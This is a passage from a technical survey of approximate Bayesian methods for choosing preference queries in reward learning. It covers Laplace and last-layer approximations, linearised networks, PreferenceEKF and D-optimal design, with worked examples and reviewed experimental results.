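A last-layer method applies the approximation only to the final linear layer and treats the rest of the network as fixed. The reward is linear in the remaining weights, so H is exact and the posterior has a single peak. But the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about the features. If two answers have the same features, it assigns probability 1 to their rewards being equal, even if no label in the training data tests this.

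*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout on language-model rewards. It scores methods higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones. Last-layer Laplace did best in most settings, although an ensemble of small networks did better when the training data came from the UltraFeedback dataset. Results depended heavily on the starting model. Last-layer Laplace did well with features from a reward model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, but with a generic language model it did worse than methods that also adjust the earlier layers. It is therefore more useful for improving an existing reward model than for building one from few labels. The paper measures the quality of the uncertainty estimates but does not test whether they lead to better queries.

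*RewardUQ* also simplifies H by dropping the weights p(1 − p), following earlier work by Das and colleagues. These weights change whenever θ̂ does, so keeping them means recomputing the whole sum after each update. Without them, a new label only adds one term. But the weights are at most 0.25, so dropping them counts every label at least four times too heavily, and even more so for queries where p is near 0 or 1. Rescaling the final uncertainty can correct the overall excess, but not the errors in how labels are weighted relative to each other.

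Applying the Laplace approximation to adapters is a compromise between applying it to the last layer and applying it to the whole network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a language model and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to some of its weight matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the Laplace approximation to these adapters alone. With LoRA, Llama2-7B still has roughly 6 million trainable parameters, whose full covariance matrix would take up about 144 terabytes. The method therefore uses Kronecker factors, which ignore the correlations between layers. Because it covers only the adapters, it also ignores the uncertainty in the frozen weights.

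According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), even these factors take so much memory that the method has to compress them further. The method also has to compute gradients through the language model at prediction time, because the variance of an output depends on its gradient with respect to the adapter parameters (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, 2026). Scoring a pool of 10,000 answers would therefore take 10,000 gradient computations in addition to the usual forward passes. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a different use for adapter-based uncertainty. When a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the uncertainty can keep it from choosing one whose score is high only by mistake.

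### Few labels and skewed posteriors

With a fixed number of parameters, the posterior usually becomes closer to Gaussian as labels accumulate. The approximation is therefore least accurate early on, when choosing queries well helps most.

Suppose the options in the one-weight example differ by 5 units instead of 1. The person's choice then makes a negative θ very unlikely, but reveals little about how large a positive θ is. The posterior looks like the right half of a bell curve with a softened edge. Its peak is close to that edge, so the Laplace approximation gives a mean of 0.46 and a variance of 0.32, while the exact values are 0.75 and 0.44. The approximation gives a probability of 0.75 that the person would make the same choice again, when the correct figure is 0.85. It therefore overestimates the expected gain from repeating the query, giving 0.37 bits instead of 0.26.

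With a non-linear reward model, the Laplace approximation can even show entropy rising when it actually falls. Suppose that r(x; θ) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), with independent N(0, 1) priors, and that the person prefers an option with x = 1 to one with x = 0. The label makes it more likely that θ₁ and θ₂ have the same sign, so the true entropy falls. But the approximation centers its Gaussian on the peak of the posterior, which is at (0, 0), where the model scores every option zero. The curvature there gives each parameter a variance of 1.33, although the true variance is still 1, and the Gaussian's entropy is 0.21 bits higher than the prior's. If we leave the second derivatives of the reward out of the curvature, the label has no effect on the Gaussian.

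A network also has far more parameters than early labels can constrain. Without those second derivatives, each comparison changes H in only one direction. After 60 labels, the Gaussian for the 5,440-weight network is still identical to the prior in at least 5,380 directions, so the scores depend heavily on the prior variance. Daxberger and colleagues recommend tuning this variance. One way is to maximize the Laplace estimate of the probability of the training labels, which requires no validation labels.

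Zhou and Biyik's results are consistent with this. With Laplace, choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random (p = 0.011), but the reward models predicted new labels much worse than those from the 200-direction method (p < 0.001). Zhou and Biyik suggest that Laplace, like the other methods that rely heavily on gradient descent, may have overfitted the eight labels each run started with. Sampling θ to make predictions may also have contributed to the lower accuracy.

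### Several peaks

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to one peak of the posterior and ignores the others. This is harmless when the other peaks are just relabellings of the same network, such as the 3.7 billion equivalent settings of a layer of ten tanh units. If these peaks are well separated, the Gaussian underestimates the posterior's entropy by log₂ of that number, or about 32 bits, but the error is the same before and after a query, so it cancels out of the expected information gain.

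Posterior peaks that make different predictions are a serious problem for the Laplace approximation. Suppose the posterior has two narrow peaks with equal probability, and a person would prefer option A to option B with probability 0.9 under one peak and 0.1 under the other. Asking the person to compare A and B has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits, because the answer would help to show which peak is right. A Gaussian around either peak gives a gain close to zero. The most valuable query in the pool can therefore get one of the lowest scores, and the mistake can't be detected from the Gaussian alone. Stanford's course book advises checking that the posterior has only one peak. For a network, that means training several times from different starting points and comparing the predictions.

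If the predictions differ, we can put a Gaussian around each peak and weight it by the probability it contains. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate of that too, proportional to

exp ℓ(θ̂) × √(det H⁻¹)

which is the height of the peak times a measure of its width. This improves on an ordinary ensemble, but it takes a separate H for every peak as well as a separate training run.

Zhou and Biyik also tested their five methods, including the ensemble, on labels from crowd workers. None of the methods predicted these labels well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in the annotators' preferences. A more accurate posterior would not help much when annotators disagree, because no single reward function describes them all.

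### Errors in the estimated gain

Researchers have analysed these errors most thoroughly for experiments with Gaussian noise. Nested Monte Carlo needs a separate inner average over θ for every simulated outcome. The Laplace approximation replaces this inner average with a formula, leaving only the outer average. Beck, Dia and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Bayesian experimental design*, show that the resulting estimate of the gain has an error of order 1/N, where N is the number of times the experiment is repeated. Taking more Monte Carlo samples doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the shape of the posterior. *Multimodal Information Gain in Bayesian Design of Experiments* (2021) notes that the estimate is biased whenever the posterior is not Gaussian.

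Beck and colleagues correct the error by using the Gaussian only to decide where to sample. If q is the Laplace approximation for a simulated outcome Y, the probability of that outcome is

p(Y) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(Y | θₘ) p(θₘ) / q(θₘ)

with θ₁, …, θ_M drawn from q. This is importance sampling. Dividing by q(θₘ) compensates for drawing some values more often than the prior would, so the average is correct even if q is not. Ordinary nested sampling draws θ from the prior, and when the data are informative, almost none of those draws explain the outcome.

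In a test with one non-linear parameter, the corrected method needed 5 inner samples to get within 0.001 of the true gain, while ordinary nested sampling needed 100,000. The corrected method also needed about 30 extra runs of the model to find each peak. At a tolerance of 0.01, it was still about a hundred times faster overall.

A single pairwise comparison doesn't need an inner average, but we can use the same idea to correct the samples of θ. We draw them from q, the Laplace approximation to the current posterior, and weight each one by prior × likelihood / q. This can correct for skewness if q is wide enough. In the example with a difference of 5 units, q is so narrow compared with the posterior's right tail that the weights have infinite variance, and a few samples can dominate the average. Using a wider Gaussian for q avoids this.

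Importance sampling can't correct for a posterior peak far from the Gaussian, because almost no samples land there. It also needs too many samples when there are many parameters. If the true posterior's variance is 10% larger than the Gaussian's in each of 4,096 independent directions, it takes about 900 million weighted samples to match one sample from the true posterior.

### Gaussian-process reward learning

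Some reward models are non-linear in the features of an option but still have a posterior with a single peak. One example is the Gaussian process, which treats the reward of each option as an unknown and assumes that options with similar features have similar rewards. Each label depends only on the difference between two of these unknowns, so the log-posterior is concave, as it is for a linear reward model.

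Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) applied the Laplace approximation to this model in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. They chose it over expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to each label's likelihood in turn and is more accurate but slower. They computed the variance of each reward difference and used it in a closed-form expression for the information gain. They fixed the reward at one reference point to zero to remove the free constant in the rewards.

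Ten people used the method to teach a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and was not given the targets' locations. A linear reward in speed and angle is always highest for an extreme shot, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus 5 random test questions, all in shuffled order.

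| Method | Test accuracy | Rating of the learned shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen queries | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.05). The accuracy figures are based on only 50 test answers, so 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions. The ratings are more convincing because people judged a shot the robot had learned.

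Actively chosen queries also beat random ones in two simulated tasks, but the result depended on the test set. Bıyık and colleagues tested on a deliberately varied set of trajectories. They explain that most randomly generated trajectories are uninteresting, such as a car that barely moves, and that when these dominate the test set, random querying can look as good as active querying or better.

Computation grows with the cube of the number of queries, because each new query can add as many as two unknown rewards. The method also needs a short list of features; the mini-golf task had only two.

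### Last-layer Laplace with a neural reward model

The size of a last-layer approximation doesn't depend on the number of queries. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compares a neural network using last-layer Laplace with a Gaussian process on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimization test whose minimum lies in a narrow, curved valley. Each query told the learner only which of two points was better. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the neural network completed all 4,000.

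They then applied their method, Bayesian RLHF, to a language model, Pythia-70M. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the method chooses two of them to compare:

1. Draw a reward function from the Laplace posterior and take the answer to which it gives the highest score.
2. Choose a rival by combining two scores. One favors answers that the reward model expects to do well, and the other favors answers whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. A setting α between 0 and 1 determines the balance, with α = 1 using only the expected quality.

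The second score measures disagreement, not the expected information gain. The baseline compared two random answers to the same prompt. The labels came from another reward model, PairRM, rather than from people.

After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs, averaged over three runs, was 59.7% with the best setting (α = 0.5) and 56.1% with the baseline. After 3,500 comparisons, it was 63.5% with the best setting (α = 1) and 54.9% with the baseline, but in a single run. These are gains of 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 6% and 14%. Guessing would give 50%, so all of these reward models were still weak.

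All five values of α beat the baseline in both experiments, which is some evidence that the choice of answers mattered but weaker evidence for the Laplace approximation. In the larger experiment, the best setting gave uncertainty no weight when choosing the rival, and the setting that used only uncertainty reached just 58.7%. The approximation also covered only the final layer's parameters, about 512 of the roughly 6 million adjusted in training. Cercola and colleagues did not test the same rule without the Laplace posterior, so the advantage may come mostly from comparing good answers with each other.

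## Linearising the reward model

Linearisation replaces the reward model, near the current estimate, with one that is linear in θ, whereas the Laplace approximation keeps the reward model and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) argue for keeping the two steps separate, because a linearised network can be combined with any method of finding the posterior. For preferences, we could use the Pólya-Gamma sampler, which works whenever the reward difference is linear in θ. Most researchers, however, combine linearisation with Laplace. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), David MacKay did this in 1992 because a Gaussian over a network's weights still gives no closed-form expression for its predictions.

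### The first-order expansion

Write Δr(θ) for the reward difference r(A; θ) − r(B; θ) and θ̂ for the current estimate. The first-order Taylor expansion is

Δr(θ) ≈ Δr(θ̂) + g · (θ − θ̂), where g = ∇r(A; θ̂) − ∇r(B; θ̂)

Each entry of the gradient g is the rate at which the predicted reward difference changes with one parameter. We use g as we would use the feature difference x in a linear reward model, but we have to recompute it whenever θ̂ changes. The linearised reward is linear only in θ, so it can still be a complicated function of the text or trajectory.

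For the earlier model r(x; θ) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x) with θ̂ = (1, 1), the predicted reward difference between an option with x = 1 and one with x = 0 is 0.76, and the gradient g is (0.76, 0.42). At θ = (1.2, 1.1), the true difference is 0.961 and the expansion gives 0.956. At θ = (−1, −1), where both parameters have the opposite sign from θ̂, the true difference is also 0.76, but the expansion gives −1.60.

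If the posterior is a Gaussian with covariance V, the linearised reward difference is also Gaussian, with mean Δr(θ̂) and variance gᵀVg. The expected information gain then needs only one-dimensional integrals, as it does for a linear reward model. The expansion is exact for a last-layer method because the reward is linear in the last layer's weights, and g there is the difference between the two options' features.

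### Why the label drops out of the covariance

Let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B, and let p = σ(Δr). The negative log-likelihood of one label is

log(1 + e^Δr) − yΔr

Its gradient with respect to θ is (p − y)g. To differentiate again, note that p changes at the rate p(1 − p)g and that g changes at the rate ∇²Δr, the matrix of second derivatives of the reward difference. The curvature of one label is therefore

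p(1 − p) ggᵀ − (y − p) ∇²Δr

The label y appears only in the term containing ∇²Δr. The second derivatives of a linear function are zero, so linearising removes that term and leaves p(1 − p)ggᵀ, which doesn't depend on the person's answer.

In the tanh example, p is 0.68. The exact curvature with respect to θ₂ is 0.24 if the person picks A and −0.40 if they pick B. Linearising gives 0.04 in both cases, which is the average of the exact values weighted by 0.68 and 0.32. Negative curvature can produce a matrix that is not a valid covariance. Linearising avoids this because the curvature it gives, p(1 − p)ggᵀ, is never negative in any direction.

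Researchers often drop the ∇²Δr part without mentioning linearisation and call the result the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. A common justification is that y − p is close to zero for a model that predicts every label correctly. Immer and colleagues point out that such a model would probably be overfitted, so they prefer to say openly that the approximation linearises the network. The justification is even weaker for preferences, because when two answers are about equally good, y − p is near ½ or −½ however well we know the person.

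The updated covariance is

V′ = (V⁻¹ + p(1 − p)ggᵀ)⁻¹ = V − p(1 − p) Vg gᵀV / (1 + p(1 − p) gᵀVg)

This is the fixed-peak shortcut from the Laplace approximation, with g in place of x, so we can score every query in the pool without refitting the model. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that, under this approximation, the information gained from a query's label equals the gain expected before the label is seen, so knowing all the labels in advance would not change which queries we choose.

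That holds only while θ̂ stays fixed. When we refit with the new label, p and g change in a way that depends on what the label is. So the formula only approximately predicts the new covariance, and it is more accurate when a single label changes θ̂ little.

*Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that applying the Laplace approximation to a linearised network gives the exact posterior of a Bayesian linear regression. Together, the two approximations reduce the problem to a linear reward with Gaussian noise, the one case that has an exact formula.

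### Predicting with the linearised network

Daxberger and colleagues warn that drawing values of θ from this Gaussian and running the original network with each can be a mistake. Immer and colleagues show why with a small example in which a model with a slope and a shift must learn a step from 0 to 1. The true posterior excludes negative slopes, but the Gaussian includes some because it is symmetric. With those slopes, the original model predicts a step down. The linearised model extrapolates from its behaviour near the posterior's peak and predicts much better.

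Averaging over samples from the Gaussian without linearising can severely reduce accuracy in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trained network classified 80.9% of the images correctly. Averaging the original network's predictions over samples from the Gaussian reduced this to 21.7%, while using the linearised network with the same Gaussian gave 81.4%. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) also found that running samples through the original network could be worse than ignoring the uncertainty, and that linearising fixed this.

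Badly wrong samples can mislead query selection because their predictions differ on almost everything. Many queries then look informative because the Gaussian is too wide, and we may learn little from their labels.

### The neural tangent view

The covariance V has a row and a column for every parameter, but we don't have to store it. A linear model with a Gaussian prior is also a Gaussian process, so we can work with similarities between queries instead. If B is the prior covariance, the similarity of queries q and q′ is

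k(q, q′) = g(q)ᵀ B g(q′)

Two queries are similar if the same changes in the parameters shift both predicted reward differences. This is a neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity built from a network's gradients. The posterior variance of the reward difference for q is

k(q, q) − kᵀ(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹k

where K holds the similarities among the labelled queries, k those between q and each labelled query, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the p(1 − p). After 60 labels K is a 60 × 60 matrix, even if the network has millions of parameters. The gradients themselves are still large. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing one for each of 10,000 answers would take 320 terabytes.

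The kernel also helps when we need the new predictions, which depend on the answer, unlike the linearised covariance. *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) uses it to approximate a network's predictions after retraining on each candidate with a hypothetical label. The paper proves that the approximation becomes accurate in a limit, and its method matched or beat the leading alternatives on several benchmarks. The theory behind such results concerns very wide networks, whose gradients hardly change during training, so one linear expansion stays accurate throughout.

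*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) develops that theory for neural reward models trained on pairwise choices. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to choose queries for language models. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward of an answer is a multiple of log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability the model now gives the answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before preference training. The gradient g is therefore computed from the language model itself.

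With high probability, the error in the predicted reward difference is provably at most a constant times √(gᵀM⁻¹g), plus a small remainder, where M is the sum of ggᵀ over the queries chosen so far. The method picks the query with the largest bound, adds its ggᵀ to M and repeats, so it can fill a whole batch without labels or retraining. It leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so a pair with an almost certain answer can score as high as one whose answer is uncertain.

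To make this feasible for a large model, Lin and colleagues take gradients only for LoRA adapters, which have 1–2% as many parameters as the full model. They compress each gradient to, for example, 8,192 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves the inner products. At that size M takes up 268 megabytes. They also rescale the gradients to the same length, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favor short answers. The theorem covers only wide, fully connected networks. The paper argues that its conclusion extends to transformers, the networks behind language models, but this is much less certain than the theorem.

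### A query that looks worthless

Suppose the reward difference for one query is θ², where θ is 0 with probability 1/2 and +2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each. If θ is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. If θ is +2 or −2, the reward difference is 4 and the person picks the first option with probability 0.98. Averaged over θ, the probability of picking the first option is 0.74, so the predicted label has an entropy of 0.825 bits. The label's entropy given θ averages 0.565 bits, and the expected information gain is the difference, 0.26 bits.

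The mean of θ is 0, where the slope of θ² is 0, so linearising around the mean makes the reward difference zero for every θ. The query then looks like a choice between two identical answers, and its estimated gain is zero. Linearising around θ = 2 instead overestimates the gain. The linearised difference is then 4θ − 4, which equals 4, −4 or −12 for the three values of θ, and the estimated gain is 0.72 bits, nearly three times the true one.

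Neural networks have such flat points too. In the tanh model, the gradient vanishes at (0, 0), halfway between each peak and its mirror image. Chang and colleagues note that a network has a zero gradient when all its weights are zero. Their method would never learn anything from there, so they start from random weights. At a trained estimate, the gradient is rarely zero, and the usual error is a distorted score.

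The amount of distortion depends on the width of the posterior. Expanding θ² to first order around m leaves out (θ − m)². For a posterior centred on m with standard deviation s, the omitted term averages s², while the linear term has a standard deviation of 2ms. With m = 2 and s = 0.2, these are 0.04 and 0.8, and the expansion is good. With s = 2 they are 4 and 8, so the omitted term is no longer small by comparison.

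These errors are therefore most likely during the first queries, when the posterior is wide. *Cubature-based uncertainty estimation for nonlinear regression models* (2024) makes the same point about experimental design in general, where data are usually scarce, and adds that the error can be very large for a highly non-linear model even if the estimate is close to the truth. Linearising is also risky when a label is surprising, because the neglected curvature is proportional to y − p, and when the posterior has several peaks, because a straight line fitted at one peak gives little information about the others. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) avoids linearising by estimating the information gain through simulation.

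A remedy that needs less computation is to treat the linearisation error as extra noise. *Non-intrusive optimal experimental design for large-scale nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems* (2024) does this for sensor placement, and proves that the best design, measured by average variance, then no longer depends on the choice of linear approximation. The extra noise makes the scores more conservative, but it wouldn't help with the θ² query. The values θ and −θ have the same effect on the label, so a straight line can't capture the relationship between θ and the label, and adding noise doesn't give the line a slope.

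Sampling θ and running the original reward model would give the right answer here, 0.26 bits, contrary to the lesson from CIFAR-10. Whether to linearise depends on which approximation is worse, the Gaussian posterior or the linear reward model. If the Gaussian is much wider than the true posterior, the original network can make absurd predictions far from the peak. If the Gaussian is about right but the reward curves sharply within it, the linearised network misses real disagreement. With few labels, both problems may occur at once.

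### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, linearises the reward model when it learns from a label but scores queries with the original network. It is based on the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a Gaussian over the hidden quantity and updates it after each measurement. The update is exact if the measurements are linear and the noise is Gaussian. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles non-linear measurements by linearising them around the current estimate. In PreferenceEKF, the hidden quantity is the reward model's parameters, and the measurements are people's choices.

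For a whole network, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of parameters and the time per label with its cube. PreferenceEKF avoids this with a method from *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021), which restricts the parameters to

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is a trained network, and the fixed matrix A maps the 200 entries of z to changes in all the weights. The covariance of z therefore has only 40,000 entries. To find A, Zhou and Biyik train the full network on eight labelled queries for 420 steps, save 200 snapshots of the weights during training, and extract the main directions in which the snapshots vary.

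Write m and V for the mean and covariance of z. For each new query, the method does the following:

1. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full network, and ask the query in the pool with the highest expected information gain.
2. Add a little uncertainty to V, 0.0001 in each direction, so that old labels never fix the parameters completely.
3. Predict the probability p that the person picks the first option, using the network at m, and compute the slope of that probability, H = p(1 − p)gᵀ. Here g is the gradient of the reward difference with respect to z.
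4. Compute S = HVHᵀ + R, the variance of the prediction error, where R is the noise in the label, and K = VHᵀ/S, the Kalman gain.
5. Once the answer y arrives, replace m by m + K(y − p) and V by V − KSKᵀ.

As in the curvature formula, y changes the mean but does not appear in the new covariance. Zhou and Biyik then refine the update by linearising again around the new mean, five times per label, so the final covariance does depend slightly on y. They found that the number of repetitions made little difference.

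The linearised update fails in the same case as before. If g is zero, H and K are also zero, and the answer does not change the posterior. For a query like the θ² example, the sampled networks would disagree, so the score would be high, but the label would have no effect. Similar queries would keep their high scores, and the method could use more labels on them.

### A fixed amount of noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label has variance p(1 − p). If we set R to this variance, each label adds HᵀH/R = p(1 − p)ggᵀ to the inverse of V, which is the curvature derived above. Chang and colleagues use the corresponding variance in their filter for classification. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) proves that such a filter is equivalent to natural gradient descent, which rescales each training step by the inverse of the Fisher information.

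PreferenceEKF uses a constant R = 0.07 instead. Zhou and Biyik chose this to allow for mistaken labels, and it is close to the variance of an answer that is wrong 7% of the time (0.065). But it gives the labels different weights from those the Bradley-Terry model implies. When p is 0.5, a label counts 3.6 times as much as it should, and when p is 0.98, only 0.28 times. Suppose that the reward difference has a variance of 1 and the person makes the choice we gave a probability of 2%. With the Bradley-Terry variance the predicted difference falls by 0.96, while with the constant it falls by 0.27. (Zhou and Biyik enter the probabilities of both options, each with this noise, which amounts to halving R. The pattern stays the same.)

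A model that changes little after a surprising answer is less affected by careless answers, but slower to correct a confident mistake. The results were sensitive to all the noise settings. If the starting variance was too large and R too small, predictions improved for a few queries and then got steadily worse. With the opposite settings, the model barely learned. Tuning these settings requires labels, which is a drawback for a method meant to reduce the number of labels needed.

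### The five-method comparison

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, the Laplace approximation and Markov chain sampling of the last layer. The reward models were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They tested the methods on 12 control tasks, including simulated running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method chose its 60 queries from a pool of 150,000, and roughly 5–15% of the computer-generated labels were wrong.

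The score in the table is the area under the learning curve, which shows how well the reward model predicts 3,000 test labels as queries accumulate. A higher score is better, and each comparison uses 12 random seeds.

| Method | Benefit of choosing queries by information gain | PreferenceEKF's lead over this method |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
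| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer Markov chain | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF tied with the Markov chain for the best score, but its choice of queries contributed little, since it did almost as well with random ones. It was often well ahead before the first query, which fits Zhou and Biyik's suggestion that methods like Laplace overfitted the starting labels. The ensemble gained the most from choosing its queries but still scored lower. I read this as good evidence that the subspace filter learns well from few labels, but weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates help it choose better queries.

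The number of networks explains part of PreferenceEKF's lead over the ensemble. PreferenceEKF can sample any number of networks, while each ensemble member needs its own training run. When all the methods used five networks, PreferenceEKF still led on average over the 12 tasks. In a separate test with three seeds, the final log-likelihood with five networks was −0.22 for PreferenceEKF and −0.52 for the ensemble. With 100 networks, it was −0.26 for PreferenceEKF and −0.31 for the ensemble.

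The difference in speed is clearer. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes per run, the ensemble took about five times as long, and the Markov chain took 780 minutes. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that this comparison favored their method, because the others reprocessed all the labels after every query. They therefore also tested the other methods with training cut to an amount of computation similar to PreferenceEKF's. The ensemble, dropout and Laplace then failed to learn the preferences. The Markov chain still learned them, but more slowly than PreferenceEKF.

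The experiments also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model's predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. PreferenceEKF had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, it came second to the ensemble with chosen queries. Both results come from a single walking task with three seeds.

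When Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots on the learned rewards, better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. All the methods performed similarly on average, either matching training on the true reward or doing slightly worse.

### Several annotators and larger models

None of the five methods gained anything from choosing queries when the labels came from crowd workers. Zhou and Biyik say they designed PreferenceEKF mainly for a single annotator, because a Gaussian has one peak and can't represent two groups with different preferences. They suggest particle filters, which track many separate guesses, but expect these to be slower.

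They also doubt whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models. Their largest test of learning from images used a pretrained image network. They first trained the whole model on 150 labelled queries, then froze the image network and applied the filter to 500 directions in the small network on top. PreferenceEKF did about as well as an ensemble, and chosen queries beat random ones on some of the three tasks but not on others.

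Because the subspace is fixed, the model cannot learn a preference that requires changing the weights in a direction outside the 200, however many queries the person answers, and the posterior does not show that anything is missing. The 200 directions normally come from training on just eight labels. Random directions need no labels, and in one task they did at least as well as the trained ones once the subspace was large enough.

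Chang and colleagues' filter lets every weight change instead of confining the weights to a fixed subspace. It stores the inverse covariance as a diagonal matrix plus a few directions, which it updates with the gradient from each new example, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of weights. On images of clothing, a network with 648,010 weights gained little from storing more than about ten directions. But on a small regression problem, a filter that stored the full covariance learned the most from each example. They did not test the filter on preferences or use it to choose queries. They suggest that active learning may need an ensemble of such filters to capture uncertainty that a single Gaussian misses.

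## Fisher information and D-optimal design

When we linearise the reward model, a label adds the query's Fisher information matrix to the inverse covariance, whichever option the person picks. In classical design theory, we choose queries using this matrix alone, without sampling from a posterior. With the last layer of a small network, a computer can score 20,000 queries this way in well under a second.

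### The information in a query

Stanford's course slides define Fisher information as the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the labels that the model predicts. For a linear reward model under Bradley-Terry, this curvature is the same for either label. If x is the feature difference and p is the probability that the person picks the first option, the Fisher information of the query is

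I(q) = p(1 − p) xxᵀ

If the labels are independent given θ, the information of a set of queries is the sum of these matrices.

By the Cramér-Rao bound, an unbiased estimate of θ can't have a variance below the inverse of the total Fisher information. Maximum likelihood comes close to this bound when there are many labels. For example, suppose a model has one weight and we ask 100 queries, each with x = 1 and p = 0.5. Their total information is 25, so the standard error of the weight is about 0.2. Halving it would take 400 queries in total.

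The factor xxᵀ is large when the two options have very different features, and the direction of x determines which combination of weights the query measures. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label, which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

In a linear model, a larger feature difference usually makes the label more predictable, so we can't maximise both the feature difference and the uncertainty of the label. With a single weight θ and feature difference x, the information is x²p(1 − p), where p = σ(θx). It is highest at θx = 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. A query with θx = 0.5, where p is 0.62, provides less than a seventh as much information.

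Stanford's slides advise choosing queries with p near 0.5, but for preferences this holds only among queries with the same feature difference. The advice comes from exams, where an examiner can make a question harder without changing how strongly the answer depends on ability. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing options that have varied features but only moderate differences in reward.

### D-, A- and G-optimality

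To compare sets of queries, we have to summarise each information matrix by a single number. The most common summaries are:

- **D-optimality:** maximise the determinant of I. This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid that contains the plausible values of θ.
- **A-optimality:** minimise the trace of I⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the parameters.
- **G-optimality:** minimise the largest value of xᵀI⁻¹x, the variance of a predicted reward difference, over the queries whose answers we want to predict.

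The A-optimal design depends on the units. If we measure length in hundreds of words instead of words, the weight for length becomes 100 times larger and its variance 10,000 times larger, so an A-optimal design will put more effort into learning that weight. The determinant of every design changes by the same factor, so the D-optimal design stays the same. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because, unlike A-optimality, it doesn't require inverting the matrix to score a batch and, unlike G-optimality, it doesn't require specifying which predictions matter.

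Adding one query to the current information has a simple effect on the determinant:

det(I + p(1 − p)xxᵀ) = det(I) × (1 + p(1 − p) xᵀI⁻¹x)

We therefore need to invert I only once to score the whole pool one query at a time.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the current information matrix is diag(4, 1). Three candidate queries have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), both with p = 0.5, and (0, 4), with p = 0.95. In a linear reward model, (0, 4) would also have p = 0.5, because it is a multiple of (0, 2). In a linearised network, the vectors are differences in gradients, so the probabilities can differ.

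| Query added | Information added | Determinant | Sum of variances | Largest prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 1.25 | 16 |
| (2, 0) | 1 for the first parameter | 5 | 1.20 | 16 |
| (0, 2) | 1 for the second parameter | 8 | 0.75 | 8 |
| (0, 4) | 0.76 for the second parameter | 7.04 | 0.82 | 9.1 |

The last column covers predictions for these three queries only. By all three criteria, (0, 2) is the best choice. It adds as much information as (2, 0), but about the parameter we know less well.

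A rule that ignores p would choose (0, 4), because it would count that query as adding 16 to the information about the second parameter. Entropy sampling would rule out (0, 4) but couldn't choose between (2, 0) and (0, 2), because their labels are equally unpredictable.

### The link to information gain

For a Gaussian posterior, the drop in entropy depends only on the determinants of the old and new covariances. Suppose the covariance is the inverse of the information matrix, with the prior's contribution included. If new queries change the matrix from I to I′, the entropy falls by

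½ log₂(det I′ / det I)

The set of queries with the largest determinant then also has the largest information gain. In the example, the gains are 0.16 bits for (2, 0), 0.50 for (0, 2) and 0.41 for (0, 4).

Kirsch and Gal show that several selection rules from deep learning approximate this quantity, even though their inventors did not derive them from information theory. One of these rules, BADGE, chooses a varied set of examples with large gradients.

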